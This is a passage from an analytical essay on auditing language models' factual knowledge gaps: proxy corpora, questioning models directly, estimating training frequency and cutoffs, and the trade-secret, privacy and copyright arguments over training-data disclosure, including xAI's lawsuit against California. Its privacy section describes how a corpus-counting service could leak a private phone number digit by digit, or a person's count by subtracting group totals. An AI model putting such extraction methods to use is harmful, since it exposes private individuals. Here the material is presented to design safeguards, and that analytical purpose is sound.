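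That is much better than the tenfold uncertainty in the Latvian politicians example. But trivia questions mostly concern fairly well-known facts, with 100 to 100,000 relevant documents each, and the corpora probably correlate less on obscure ones. The overall correlation can also be high when a corpus is missing a subject. C4's correlations with the other three web collections are 0.95 to 0.97, even though its word filter had deleted many pages about sexuality, medicine and law.

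Kandpal and colleagues also used OpenWebText as a proxy for the secret training data of OpenAI's GPT-3, scaling its counts up to the presumed size of GPT-3's corpus. Accuracy rose with the estimated count, much as it did for the open models. They put this result in an appendix because they were unsure about the model's data, size and later training. However, the corpus's total size would not matter for ranking subjects.

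Page views and word frequency lists take less work to use than searching a corpus, but Gottesman and colleagues found that page views tracked accuracy less well than counts of how often the subject and answer appear together. Fouilhé and colleagues chose a public word list partly so that they could treat open and secret corpora the same way. An earlier study had used counts from Pythia's own corpus and found that models rely more on memory for countries that are mentioned often. Using the word list, Fouilhé and colleagues found the same pattern in every Pythia model except the smallest, but not in two large Qwen3 models, whose secret corpus may not match the list. They note that any frequency study of a model with secret data has this problem.

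### Did the proxy or the theory fail in medicine?

One proxy, how often a medical concept appears in hospital discharge summaries, barely predicted how often models invented codes for it. *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on discharge summaries with certain phrases marked. The models had to supply each phrase's code in SNOMED CT, an international catalogue of medical concepts. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current US edition. The researchers estimated how common each concept is by running software over 100,000 discharge summaries. The correlation between a concept's frequency and the share of invented codes was −0.04.

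The proxy seems more at fault than the theory. Doctors constantly write "MCH", an abbreviation for a routine blood measurement, without its SNOMED code. Such abbreviations were among the phrases for which the models most often invented codes. According to the theory, whether a model invents a code depends on how often the training text gives the term and its code together, and hospital notes are a poor guide to that.

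The codes fit the theory rather well. They are arbitrary, like birthdays, so a model that hasn't learned one can only guess. The exception is the last digit, which anyone can calculate from the others. In most of the tests, that digit was wrong in over 99% of the malformed codes, so the models had evidently made those codes up rather than copied them from a document.

Born and colleagues may also have missed a real relationship because of how they calculated the correlation. They compared single concepts, and even counts from a model's own corpus reached correlations of only 0.15 to 0.22 on single questions. Half of the concepts in their dataset appeared no more than twice, so many of the error rates rest on very few answers. They also left out wrong answers that were real codes for a different concept. Judging by the published accuracy figures, these made up roughly 41–56% of the answers,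 far more than the invented codes. A fairer test would count web pages that contain both the term and its code, and compare those counts with all wrong answers.

Public text predicted gaps better in a study that looked for a drug and a disease together. *CLADE* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) took known links between drugs and diseases and checked whether the drug's Wikipedia article or related research abstracts named the disease. Qwen2.5-7B answered 65.7% of questions correctly when the text named the disease and 32.0% when it named neither the disease nor its broader family, though some of the correct answers in the second group were probably guesses. Mentioning only the family, such as "hyperlipidemia" for a particular inherited form of it, made no reliable difference.

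This distinction is useful but coarse. The text named the exact disease for only 22.5% of the facts in a larger sample. An auditor using this proxy would have to put most of the remaining facts in the same bottom group, without knowing which ones the model had learned from elsewhere.

### Asking the model

An auditor can question a model directly instead of inferring what it learned. Suppose the auditor lists every decision of a regional court, draws 400 at random and asks the model which judge wrote each one. If 120 answers are false, the estimated hallucination rate is 30%, and the true rate is probably within 4.5 percentage points of that. With 400 questions, the margin is never more than about five points, whether the list has 20,000 decisions or 20 million. Halving the margin takes four times as many questions. The result already includes the effects of filtering, repetition, post-training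 and abstention, so the auditor doesn't need to know about them.

Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Legal Fictions*, showed how far this approach can go. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of the US federal courts, balanced by year and, below the Supreme Court, by region. Legal databases supplied the answers to nine of their 14 kinds of question, such as who wrote an opinion or which court issued it. They put over 800,000 queries to four models. On questions with known answers, the hallucination rate ranged from 58% for GPT-4 to 88% for Llama 2. (Both models are now very old.)

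An auditor could mostly have predicted from fame which subjects the models knew best. The models did best on the Supreme Court and worst on district courts. Within the Supreme Court, errors fell sharply for roughly the most prominent tenth of cases. But among the regional appeals courts, the models did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential, so a ranking by reputation would have been badly wrong there. A disclosed list of sources would probably not have helped either, because a single entry for American case law would cover all the circuits.

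Dahl and colleagues also found a way to test models on topics that have no answer key. They asked a model the same question twice, with some randomness in its replies, and used GPT-4 to check whether the two answers contradicted each other. If they did, at least one had to be false. The contradiction rate is a minimum error rate, because a model can give the same false answer twice. For example, GPT-4 tended to claim that litigation had ended with the Supreme Court's decision, when many cases go back to a lower court. Even so, the models contradicted themselves on at least 63% of questions about a case's central holding, the legal principle it established.

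Later studies have compared places and kinds of legal source. Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025), in *Place Matters*, wrote 100 everyday legal problems and asked three commercial models how the law would treat each one in Los Angeles, London and Sydney. Lawyers then looked up the law the models had cited. Hallucination rates differed significantly between the cities, although all three have laws written in English. The researchers asked each question ten times, and answers that a model repeated more consistently were much less likely to be false. On subjects without an answer key, an auditor could treat inconsistent answers as a warning sign.

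In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a single law graduate checked the citations in LLM answers and found that 66.9% of references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of references to statutes. A hospital or law firm could act on a difference that large without knowing the training data.

Researchers have to start their questioning again with each new model, which may not be better than the last. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) cites a comparison of eight generations of ChatGPT models in which the rate of false legal citations did not consistently fall. GPT-5.1 invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024.

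### Searching for weak subjects automatically

An auditor doesn't have to choose all the subjects in advance. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, wrote a program that searches Wikipedia for a model's weak spots:

1. It picks 40 random paragraphs from 13 broad categories, and GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions about each, including rewordings.
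2. The model under test answers without seeing the paragraphs.
3. The program finds paragraphs similar in meaning to those on which the model got most questions wrong, and repeats the test on 40 of these.
4. It keeps following the trails that lead to more errors and drops the others.

After 20 rounds the model has answered 20,000 questions. In a comparison using fewer questions, the models got an average of 38% of the program's questions wrong, against 30% for those from AutoBencher, an earlier automated method. When Song and colleagues replaced the similarity search with random selection, the error rate barely rose from round to round. Weak spots therefore seem to cluster by subject, and an auditor working from disclosed data would also rely on that clustering.

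These prices make it harder to justify disclosure as a way to save money. Writing and answering 20,000 questions cost about $41 for GPT-4o, and between $29 and $77 across the eight models. At GPT-4o's price, the 700,000 questions needed to cover 5,000 narrow subjects would cost about $1,400. The actual cost would be higher, because 25 questions about one paragraph reveal less than 25 about separate facts. Checking the answers need not cost much either, since students who checked 1,000 of the generated questions against the source paragraphs found no errors.

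But all this requires a reliable text to generate questions from. The program cannot find a gap in the model's knowledge of a town council that Wikipedia doesn't cover. It also searches for errors, so its 38% is not an estimate of how often a model is wrong about Wikipedia as a whole. An auditor would need a separate random sample for that, with open questions that let the model abstain.

Song and colleagues' results also suggest that auditing one model only partly substitutes for auditing another. GPT-4o mini's answers to the questions that had exposed GPT-4o's weaknesses correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.92. The correlations between Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o were only 0.4 to 0.5. Differences in training data may explain part of this, but so may differences in size and post-training.

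### Estimating frequency from a model's internals

With access to a model's parameters, researchers can estimate how often it saw a name in training. As a model reads, it represents each word as a long list of numbers. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied how these numbers lead from a subject to an answer, such as from Miles Davis to the trumpet. For some kinds of fact, a single formula approximates this step for nearly every subject:

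answer = W × subject + b

The same W and b that map Miles Davis to the trumpet also map Cat Stevens to the guitar. The researchers fitted the formula to eight examples of each kind of fact and tested it on others. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model, how well the formula worked correlated at 0.82 with how often subjects and answers appeared together in the corpus. It worked consistently for kinds of fact whose subjects and answers appeared together at least about 1,000 times on average. For a 1-billion-parameter OLMo, that threshold was about 4,000.

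Merullo and colleagues then tried to infer training data frequencies from the language model itself. They trained a statistical model on one language model, for which they had the counts, and used it to estimate frequencies in another's training corpus. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten of the true count.

| Basis of the estimate | Answer alone, GPT-J | Answer alone, OLMo | Subject and answer together, GPT-J | Subject and answer together, OLMo |
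|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the formula fits | 65% | 49% | 76% | 68% |
| The model's probabilities and accuracy | 42% | 41% | 66% | 60% |
| The average frequency every time | 31% | 41% | 57% | 67% |

The method clearly detects something about how often the answer appears on its own. The researchers judge its estimates of the joint count, which is the better predictor of errors, to be barely better than always guessing the average. The estimates can also be erratic. Princess Diana was mentioned 27,094 times, but the method estimated 5,826 mentions when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

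An estimate within a factor of ten would not have helped with the Latvian politicians, because the auditor in that example started with the same uncertainty. The method might still identify a subject that is a hundred times rarer in a secret corpus than in public ones, if it works on larger models. Merullo and colleagues tested models with at most 7 billion parameters.

Outsiders cannot use the formula on the leading commercial models. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) found no closed model that gives access to its internal states, and only some early ones that gave the probability of whatever token a researcher chose. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which Demir tested in October 2026, returns a probability for each option in a multiple-choice question. But in Merullo and colleagues' experiments, probabilities were a much weaker guide to frequency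 than the formula.

### Estimating how recent the data is

Outsiders can estimate the date of a model's training data better than how often something appears in it. *Dated Data* (2024) tests how well a model predicts versions of the same text from different months. If a model predicts the March version of a set of Wikipedia articles better than the later ones, it probably learned mostly from text of about that age. That date, called the "effective cutoff", often differs greatly from the one the provider reports, and it can vary between sources within one model's training data.

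Some providers have not reported a training cutoff date, and asking the model for one is unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) lists the dates providers report and the answers models generate alongside estimates based on the models' behaviour, which sometimes show more than one apparent cutoff.

| Model | Provider's date | Model's own claim | Estimate from behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | August 2023 | 2021 | April and August 2023 |
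| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023 and December 2024 |
| Amazon Nova Pro | None | October 2023 | February 2023 and May 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3, March 2025 version | None | September 2023 | July 2024 |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the later estimate is within a month of Anthropic's date. The estimates are less precise for particular facts. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) tested small OLMo 2 models on 18 facts that change regularly and found that a model could be up to date on some and years behind on others. Official dates aren't exact either. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model may know of events up to a few months after its stated cutoff.

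Auditors would learn more from a breakdown of dates by source than from the single collection date in the EU form. *Dated Data* measured effective cutoffs without the training data, but explaining them required open corpora. It found that new versions of Common Crawl contain a good deal of old text, and that deduplication software misses near-identical copies. A provider could truthfully report a collection date of August 2026 for a corpus in which most pages about a subject were ten years old.

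### What disclosure could still add

Where a good reference text exists, auditors could usually decide where to look more cheaply without disclosed data. Asking 20 questions on each of 5,000 subjects would cost about $200 at the GPT-4o price. Each result would be uncertain by about 20 points, but that is enough to set aside the subjects where the model does best and test the rest more thoroughly. Disclosure would be more valuable for suggesting subjects that nobody had thought to list. For example, C4's list of banned words might have led auditors to test same-sex marriage law.

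The case for disclosure is stronger for subjects without an answer key, such as the recent history of a small language community. Contradictions between a model's answers reveal some errors there, but not those it repeats every time. If the provider reported almost no training text on the subject, users would have a reason to distrust even consistent answers. The auditor could not calculate an error rate from that report, because the number of times a subject appears in the data predicts little by itself about whether the model knows rare facts, and the model might decline to answer when it doesn't know.

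Disclosure could also help explain a bad result. If a model gives false answers about a drug that hundreds of its training documents describe correctly, adding more documents is unlikely to help, and the provider should examine the model's post-training. If there are no such documents, the model probably lacks the facts, and the provider needs either to add them or to train the model more on abstaining. A regulator might care about this difference, but a hospital choosing between two models mainly needs to know which one is wrong less often. Calderon and colleagues' test for stored facts, which requires no access to the corpus, is also a partial substitute for disclosure.

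Another use is to check whether the test itself was in the training data. Closed-book questions are meant to measure which facts a model learned in training. But if the provider trained the model on a published set of questions, the model may do much better on those questions than on other facts about the same subject.

Demir looked for this in a legal test built from public court opinions. Given only a case's citation and five possible holdings, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose correctly 74.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, so it had clearly learned a lot of case law. But when Demir gave the models the full passages with fictitious names and citations, their accuracy fell by at most 5.7 points, so they did not depend on recognising the cases. Neither result shows whether the passages were in the training data, and Demir notes that outsiders cannot measure this directly for closed models.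 A provider could settle the question by offering membership access. Otherwise, auditors can write new questions for each audit if they have enough verified facts.

Licensed and synthetic text is the hardest part of a corpus to replace with a proxy. The five collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared consist of public text, so their agreement is not evidence about newspaper archives a provider has bought or documents its own models have written. OpenAI generates extra text for scarce subjects. If that text is accurate and the model learns from it, an auditor using a proxy corpus would expect gaps in subjects that OpenAI has strengthened. A list of those subjects would let the auditor correct the ranking of expected gaps before asking the model any questions. Without the list, the auditor would have to find the mistake by testing each subject, which is easy for chemistry but much harder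 for a subject with no answer key.

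## Do trade secrets, privacy and copyright justify keeping the data secret?

Licensed and synthetic text is the hardest part of a corpus for outsiders to estimate, and providers are especially reluctant to describe it. The usual objections to disclosure are that it would give away trade secrets, expose personal data and invite copyright lawsuits. These are good reasons not to publish the text itself, and some also apply to a full list of sources. They are much weaker reasons not to publish roughly how much text covers each subject, which an auditor would find more useful than a list of sources.

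### Why training data can be a trade secret

Under both California and federal law, information is a trade secret if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. Even a list of ordinary websites might qualify, because a new combination of well-known information can be a trade secret. Competitors are free to work out the same information for themselves, but the owner permanently loses trade secret protection by publishing it.

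xAI's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) is a detailed statement of the providers' case. xAI, which makes the Grok models, filed it to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against the company. It claims secrets in where its data comes from, how large its datasets are and how it cleans them. One of its examples is legal text. Many developers would think of collecting decisions from court websites. Fewer might think of the legal website Justia or the Government Publishing Office, and one might assemble its own set of briefs on common legal questions. A rival who saw these sources on a list could start collecting the same material.

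Proportions and filters may be worth even more than names. The experiments with invented biographies showed that junk text and small changes in the mixture can greatly affect how much a model learns. A provider presumably has to train many trial models to find the best mixture, and a rival who could see that mixture would save the expense.

xAI also argues that companies are unlikely to invest in innovations they cannot protect. This could affect knowledge gaps directly. If a provider paid for a rare medical archive and then had to tell its rivals about it, the next provider might not bother to look for one, and future models might know less about rare diseases.

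EU lawmakers accepted part of this reasoning. Recital 107, in the AI Act's introductory text, calls for a summary that is "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed" and takes account of trade secrets. The European Commission therefore asks for more detail about public datasets, because anyone can already see them, and for little about licensed data, because the rightsholders who signed the contracts already know about it. It also aimed to keep the details of how providers curate their data confidential. This serves auditors poorly, because they can already examine public datasets, while much of the difference between companies' corpora comes from licensed text and curation.

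### xAI's case against California

xAI, now called SpaceXAI according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, sued on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. The company called its training datasets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The next day it posted a brief disclosure that it said revealed no secrets, but it feared that the state would demand more. It asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would have protected it from enforcement while the case continued. Judge Jesus Bernal refused on 4 March 2026.

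| Claim | xAI's argument | Judge Bernal's provisional view |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Publishing a trade secret destroys it, so the state has to pay | Datasets might be trade secrets, but xAI wrote about the industry in general and not about its own data |
| Free speech | The state cannot make a company describe its data without a very strong reason | The law probably concerns commercial speech, which has less protection |
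| Vagueness | The law does not define "dataset" or the detail that a "high-level summary" needs | The list of 12 topics probably makes the duty clear enough |

The property claim relies on the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In a 1984 case involving Monsanto, the Supreme Court held that this protection can cover trade secrets. xAI argues that a secret's whole value lies in the owner's power to exclude others, so forced publication takes all of that value. According to PPC Land (2026), the judge noted that xAI had acknowledged that many AI companies use overlapping datasets. xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusual in size, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A company in this position has to describe its secret to protect it, though courts can let it do so in sealed documents.

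xAI's free speech claim came closer to succeeding. A law that regulates commercial speech survives if it directly advances a substantial public interest and is no more extensive than necessary. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces Judge Bernal's example of a consumer who wants to know whether a developer used certain medical data so they can judge whether the model is reliable enough for their purposes. Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim. He also acknowledged later evidence might show that high-level summaries are of limited use to consumers.

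That evidence would not be hard to find. Nobody can tell from OpenAI's or Anthropic's California filing whether the company used a particular medical dataset. xAI argues that consumers care about how a model performs, so test results would serve them better than a description of the data. For consumers, this seems largely right. But a summary too vague to help them is probably also too vague to reveal a trade secret. The law firm Goodwin (2026) points out that xAI's claims depend on whether the law requires companies to disclose any trade secrets at all.

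Another part of xAI's argument supports disclosure to researchers. The company maintains that ordinary consumers lack the expertise to judge a model by its data, while competitors would study the details, see what they were missing and fill the gaps. Independent researchers have much of the same expertise. If a competitor could tell from the data where Grok was likely to be strong, an auditor should be able to get some idea of its likely weaknesses. Competitors do have the advantage that they can test their guesses by training large models. xAI also had an obvious interest in making the data sound informative to rivals.

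xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard arguments on 18 November 2026. The court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* The district court has paused its own proceedings, and the law remains in force. California maintains that xAI has not identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect. At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked the state's lawyers where the power to demand such information would end.

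Several outside groups have supported California. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that courts should apply a relaxed standard to laws that give people accurate information about products. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that a group of AI researchers and two organisations told the court that nobody can meaningfully assess a model without basic information about its training data. That claim is too strong for factual errors, because Dahl and colleagues measured four models' knowledge of case law just by asking them questions.

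The appeals court is deciding only whether to grant temporary relief, but Transformer reports that legal experts fear a ruling for the company could undermine other transparency laws, existing and future. *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes AB 2013 as modest on its face. A law that required document totals for hundreds of subjects would go much further, so it would presumably be harder to defend.

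xAI also cites a 2002 appeals-court opinion in a case about cigarette ingredients, according to which a state should have to show more than a possible benefit before it destroys valuable trade secrets. Supporters of subject totals could try to meet that standard with an experiment. They could rank subjects for an open model such as Apertus from its totals alone, and check whether this ranking predicts false answers better than one based on public statistics.

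### What rivals could learn from subject totals

Auditors and rivals would both mainly want to know how a secret corpus differs from public text. If a provider's data closely resembled public corpora, describing it would do the provider little harm, but auditors could already have estimated most of it. A description of unusual sources would be more useful to both auditors and rivals. A disclosure rule can therefore avoid the conflict between helping auditors and protecting the provider only if it gives auditors information that is less useful to rivals.

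The usual reply to the trade-secret objection is that open projects such as Olmo 3 and Apertus have published their data and still produced working models. A commercial provider might still lose something by doing the same, because it depends on selling access to a model that rivals cannot copy, and the institutions behind these projects do not. But the projects leave less to keep secret, since anyone can now download a complete recipe for building a model. The remaining secrets are probably private sources, better filters and synthetic text.

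Subject totals look safer than a recipe because they do not name any source. But a rival could work backwards from them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a provider combines general web text, of which 1% is about medicine, with a licensed medical archive, of which 60% is about medicine. The provider publishes only that 6.9% of the whole corpus is about medicine. If a is the archive's share of the corpus, then

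1% × (1 − a) + 60% × a = 6.9%

A rival who can estimate the other two percentages will find that a is 10%. Each additional subject adds another equation, so if a provider with 20 sources published exact totals for 300 subjects, rivals would have far more equations than unknowns and might work out much of the mixture.

Rounding each figure to the nearest power of ten makes this harder. The provider would then report 10% for medicine, which could mean anything from about 3% to 32%, so the archive's share could be between 4% and 52%. Hundreds of rounded figures would narrow this range, perhaps considerably if the rival knew exactly what each source contained. A rival usually wouldn't know this, because the archive is private and filtering changes the contents of the public sources. Rounded totals therefore reveal less than a recipe would, though a rival could learn more by combining them than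 from any one figure.

Totals would also leave out a lot that rivals want to know. A company that learned its competitor had 50 million documents about case law would know that more legal text might be worth having. It would not know who had sold the documents, how the competitor had cleaned them or how often the competitor had trained its model on each one. The company could also have learned that the model was good at law by testing it with legal questions, so the totals would often confirm something it already suspected.

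A provider could reveal even less by publishing only a list of the subjects that have few documents in its final training text. The list would show auditors suspected gaps, and rivals would learn mostly what the provider lacks. OpenAI evidently knows some of these subjects already, since it generates synthetic text where data is scarce. Providers would probably dislike publicizing their weaknesses, but customers have a strong interest in knowing them.

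The trade-secret objection is strongest against publishing exact data mixtures, filtering software and the names of private sources. It is much weaker against publishing rounded totals, and weaker still against naming the versions of Common Crawl a provider used, because the archive is public and a version number does not show which pages the provider kept.

### Personal data

Audits of public datasets have found that large web corpora contain email addresses, phone numbers and other details about private people. Many of these people never chose to put the information online. Publishing a corpus would spread it further, gather it in one searchable place and preserve pages that their owners had since deleted. Publishing user data would do more harm. OpenAI trains on data from products such as ChatGPT, and people may have told the chatbot things they have told nobody else.

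The EU form and California's law avoid this problem by asking only for descriptions. Most totals would be harmless too. If a provider reported that its corpus had 75,000 documents about minor Latvian politicians, nobody would learn anything about a particular politician. A table of languages would also reveal nothing about individuals, and neither would most lists of websites, although the address of a personal blog may contain its owner's name. Auditors can check many of the subjects they care about, such as drugs, villages and court decisions, without asking about private individuals.

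A published random sample would be much riskier. Even if it held only one document in every 1,000, some of those documents would contain private information. Software can remove obvious items such as email addresses, but a page can still identify someone by the combination of their town, job and illness.

A counting service is harder to judge, because it can leak text without displaying any. Suppose a page in the corpus gives the phone number of Anna Liepiņa, an invented private person. Latvian phone numbers have eight digits. Someone could ask how often the phrase "Anna Liepiņa, tel." occurs followed by 0, then by 1, and so on. If only one page contains that phrase, only the correct digit will return a count above zero. They could recover the whole number by repeating this for each position, which would take at most 80 queries. A service as fast as Infini-gram could answer those within a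 minute or so.

Even a single query can reveal something about a person if their name is rare. If a service reports that one document mentions both a rare name and "bankruptcy", the user learns that such a document probably exists and may be able to guess what it says. With a common name like Jānis Bērziņš, the document could be about any of many people. So the risk is greatest for people who seldom appear in the corpus.

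Facts that seldom appear are also the ones an auditor most wants to count. A service could refuse to report any count below ten, but an auditor then couldn't tell a fact that appears nine times from one that is missing. It could instead report only totals for groups, such as all 2,500 politicians, but someone could then request the total for the same group without one member and subtract to find that member's count. Technical safeguards can make such tricks harder, usually by making the counts less exact.

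Privacy can also be a reason for more disclosure. The European Commission hopes that summaries will help people exercise their rights under data protection law, for instance by showing in one place what a provider scraped from the web and what it collected from its users. As Shen and colleagues point out, a model's answers can't reveal whether the provider had people's consent to use their data. But a tool that let Anna Liepiņa search the corpus for her own data would also let others search for it, unless the tool verified users' identities.

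Privacy therefore justifies keeping the text, random samples and unrestricted searches from the general public, but not withholding a mixture table or a list of thinly covered subjects.

### Copyright and the incentive to be vague

A provider that names its sources may give their owners grounds to sue. US courts have not settled whether companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026). The main dispute is over fair use, which allows some copying without a licence.

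Courts have so far ruled both for and against companies accused of copying. A judge in California held that Meta's training on authors' books was fair use. Thirteen of the authors then asked permission to appeal, citing conflicting rulings on the question (Law360's *Meta AI Order Offers Novel Question For 9th Circ., Authors Say*). An appeals court ruled against a legal research startup in a dispute over content from the legal database Westlaw, but stressed that this was not a generative AI case (Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*).

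The largest pending case combines lawsuits by the Authors Guild, *The New York Times* and others against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein to decide the fair-use question without a trial. In November he accepted 56 briefs from outside groups (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from the works instead of reproducing them. The publishers call the training unlicensed copying that produces competing products.

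The publishers are suing OpenAI over 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). US law normally sets a minimum of $750 per infringed work for owners who qualify for fixed damages, so if OpenAI lost and every work qualified, it would owe at least $8.1 billion. Some works probably would not qualify, and OpenAI may win, but a company's lawyers would have to consider the possibility of damages on that scale. The EU's maximum fine for an inadequate summary would probably be much smaller.

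Where a provider got its data can also matter in itself. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion after a federal judge found that it had stored over 7 million pirated books (Mills, 2026, *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements*). An honest list of sources would reveal a pirate library, whereas a description such as "publicly available information" would not. New copyright suits against AI companies were still arriving in October 2026 (Guo, 2026, *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from October 2026*), so a provider that published a precise list now could expect rightsholders to read it closely.

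Fear of lawsuits would explain much of the vagueness in the public summaries, including the missing names of crawled websites. This is an inference, because providers have not said that they are avoiding lawsuits, and trade secrets could explain the same omissions. The summaries' grades are consistent with the inference. Bria trains its image model only on licensed pictures, and the Apertus team removes websites that have opted out of AI crawling. Both have relatively little to fear from rightsholders, and both have published highly rated summaries.

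Secrecy gives providers only limited protection from lawsuits. The Authors Guild and *The New York Times* both sued in 2023, before either disclosure law applied. During a lawsuit, a court can order a company to show its training data to the other side. xAI itself cites the confidentiality orders that courts have issued in such cases. Vague summaries therefore protect providers mainly from authors and small publishers who cannot afford to sue on a suspicion.

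It is also unclear why the public should let providers use secrecy to protect themselves from copyright claims. A provider will have much less to fear from naming its sources if training on copyrighted work turns out to be lawful, and if it doesn't, the provider is asking to hide evidence from people it has harmed. Providers can more reasonably complain that, while the law is uncertain, a company that describes its data honestly takes a risk that its vaguer competitors avoid. Strict enforcement would reduce this disadvantage by making all of them equally specific.

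Some demands from rightsholders would be very difficult to meet. AB 412, another Californian bill, would require developers to identify the copyrighted works they trained on. Lawmakers delayed it in 2025 (Mullin, 2025, *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out*) and were considering it again in June 2026. Techdirt's *California's AB 412 Still Demands AI Developers Do The Impossible* (2026) objects that the necessary information often does not exist. Ordinary web pages rarely come with a reliable record of who owns each photograph, quotation or comment. Counting the documents about a subject would not require knowing who owns them.

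The copyright objection applies to lists of works and websites, and less obviously to counting services and membership access. A publisher could take one distinctive sentence from each of its articles and check whether the corpus contains it. At a tenth of a second per query, checking 10.8 million works would take under two weeks. Publishers could therefore use a service built for auditors to compile the list of works that providers want to avoid publishing, unless the operator restricted who could use the service and for what. Lists of websites could also help people who want to tamper with training data decide where to plant false text. Totals by subject would rarely help anyone show that a provider had copied a particular work.

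### Which works, or how much text?

Rightsholders and auditors both ask for transparency, but they need to know different things.

| | Rightsholder | Auditor of knowledge gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Did the provider copy my work? | How much text covers this subject? |
| Unit of interest | A work or a website | A subject or a fact |
| Repeated copies | One copy may be enough for a claim | The number affects what the model learns |
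| Text out of copyright | Irrelevant | As useful as any other text |
| Filtering | Matters if it removed the work | Matters if it removed most text on a subject |

Copyright protects the way an author expresses something, not the facts themselves. If 30 newspapers report in their own words which party a Latvian councillor belonged to, there may be 30 rightsholders with separate claims. An auditor would treat the articles as 30 chances for the model to learn one fact. The auditor's prediction about whether the model knows that fact would be the same whether the provider had licensed the articles, copied them without permission or taken them from an archive that was out of copyright.

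With a complete list of works, an auditor could, for example, look up the books' subjects and estimate how many concern medicine. But the list would not show how many times the provider had repeated each book, and most training text comes from web pages that nobody has catalogued by subject. A novelist could not tell from the total for fiction in a table of subjects whether the provider had used her book.

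Some of the European Commission's stated aims are closer to an auditor's. It suggests that companies building products on a model could use the summary to assess how diverse the training data is and correct for what is missing. They would need at least rough amounts for each language, region and subject, which the form does not ask for. A field for rounded subject totals would give auditors a better idea of where to look for gaps and create much less legal risk for providers than naming datasets and websites.

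## Could controlled access give auditors what public summaries leave out?

A provider could answer outsiders' questions about its training text without releasing it. It could run a service that reports counts from the text, admit approved researchers to a secure room, or open the text to a regulator that publishes only results. No one seems to have used these methods to find knowledge gaps in commercial models, so the evidence about them comes mainly from search data, social media and copyright lawsuits.

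### A counting service run by the provider

An approved auditor would submit names, phrases or pairs of names, and the provider would return only the number of documents that contain each. To run these searches, the provider could use an index like Infini-gram's, which takes about 7 bytes per token. A corpus of 12 trillion tokens would then need about 84 terabytes of storage, which is very little for a company that trains large models.

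Most of the expense would come from vetting the users. In a comparable scheme, the EU's Digital Markets Act requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised records of what people search for and click on. The July 2026 rules, set out in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, require an independent auditor to approve each recipient before it gets any data, and again at least once a year. Google may charge for its extra costs plus a reasonable return.

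Users could abuse a counting service to extract private details or to compile lists of copyrighted works. The provider could abuse it too, because it would see every query. It could learn which subjects an auditor was about to test and add training text on those alone. The model would then do well on the tested subjects, and the auditor would wrongly expect the same of the others. The auditor could make this harder by mixing the real subjects with several times as many decoys.

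### How protecting the counts hides rare facts

To protect private individuals, the service could withhold small counts or add random noise to all counts. For example, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026), Google's first search dataset included only queries that signed-in users had entered at least 30 times worldwide in 13 months. The rival search engine DuckDuckGo complained that this removed over 99% of distinct queries. Google replied that it knew of no other method that would protect people as well and keep the data useful.

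The Commission's final rules rely less on how often people typed a whole query. They remove queries that are unusually long or contain rare terms, such as full names, and place each user in a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language. MLex's *Google says privacy at risk in EU 'overreach'* reports that Google had objected to an earlier draft for its "dangerously ineffective privacy protections". Even under rules that Google considered too weak, the name of a little-known person would be among the first data removed.

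The same would happen with training text. Suppose a service reports how many documents mention each of the 2,500 minor Latvian politicians in the earlier example. It could withhold every count below 50. Alternatively, it could add a random number x to each count, choosing x so that its probability is proportional to

e^(−|x| ÷ 20)

The noise is then within 20 of zero 63% of the time and within 60 of zero 95% of the time. The 20 comes from assuming that one document names at most 20 of the politicians, so adding it to the corpus raises at most 20 counts by one each. With this much noise, adding or removing any single document changes the probability of any set of answers by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7. Computer scientists call this kind of guarantee differential privacy.

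The last column of the table uses the same BLOOM rule as the earlier example.

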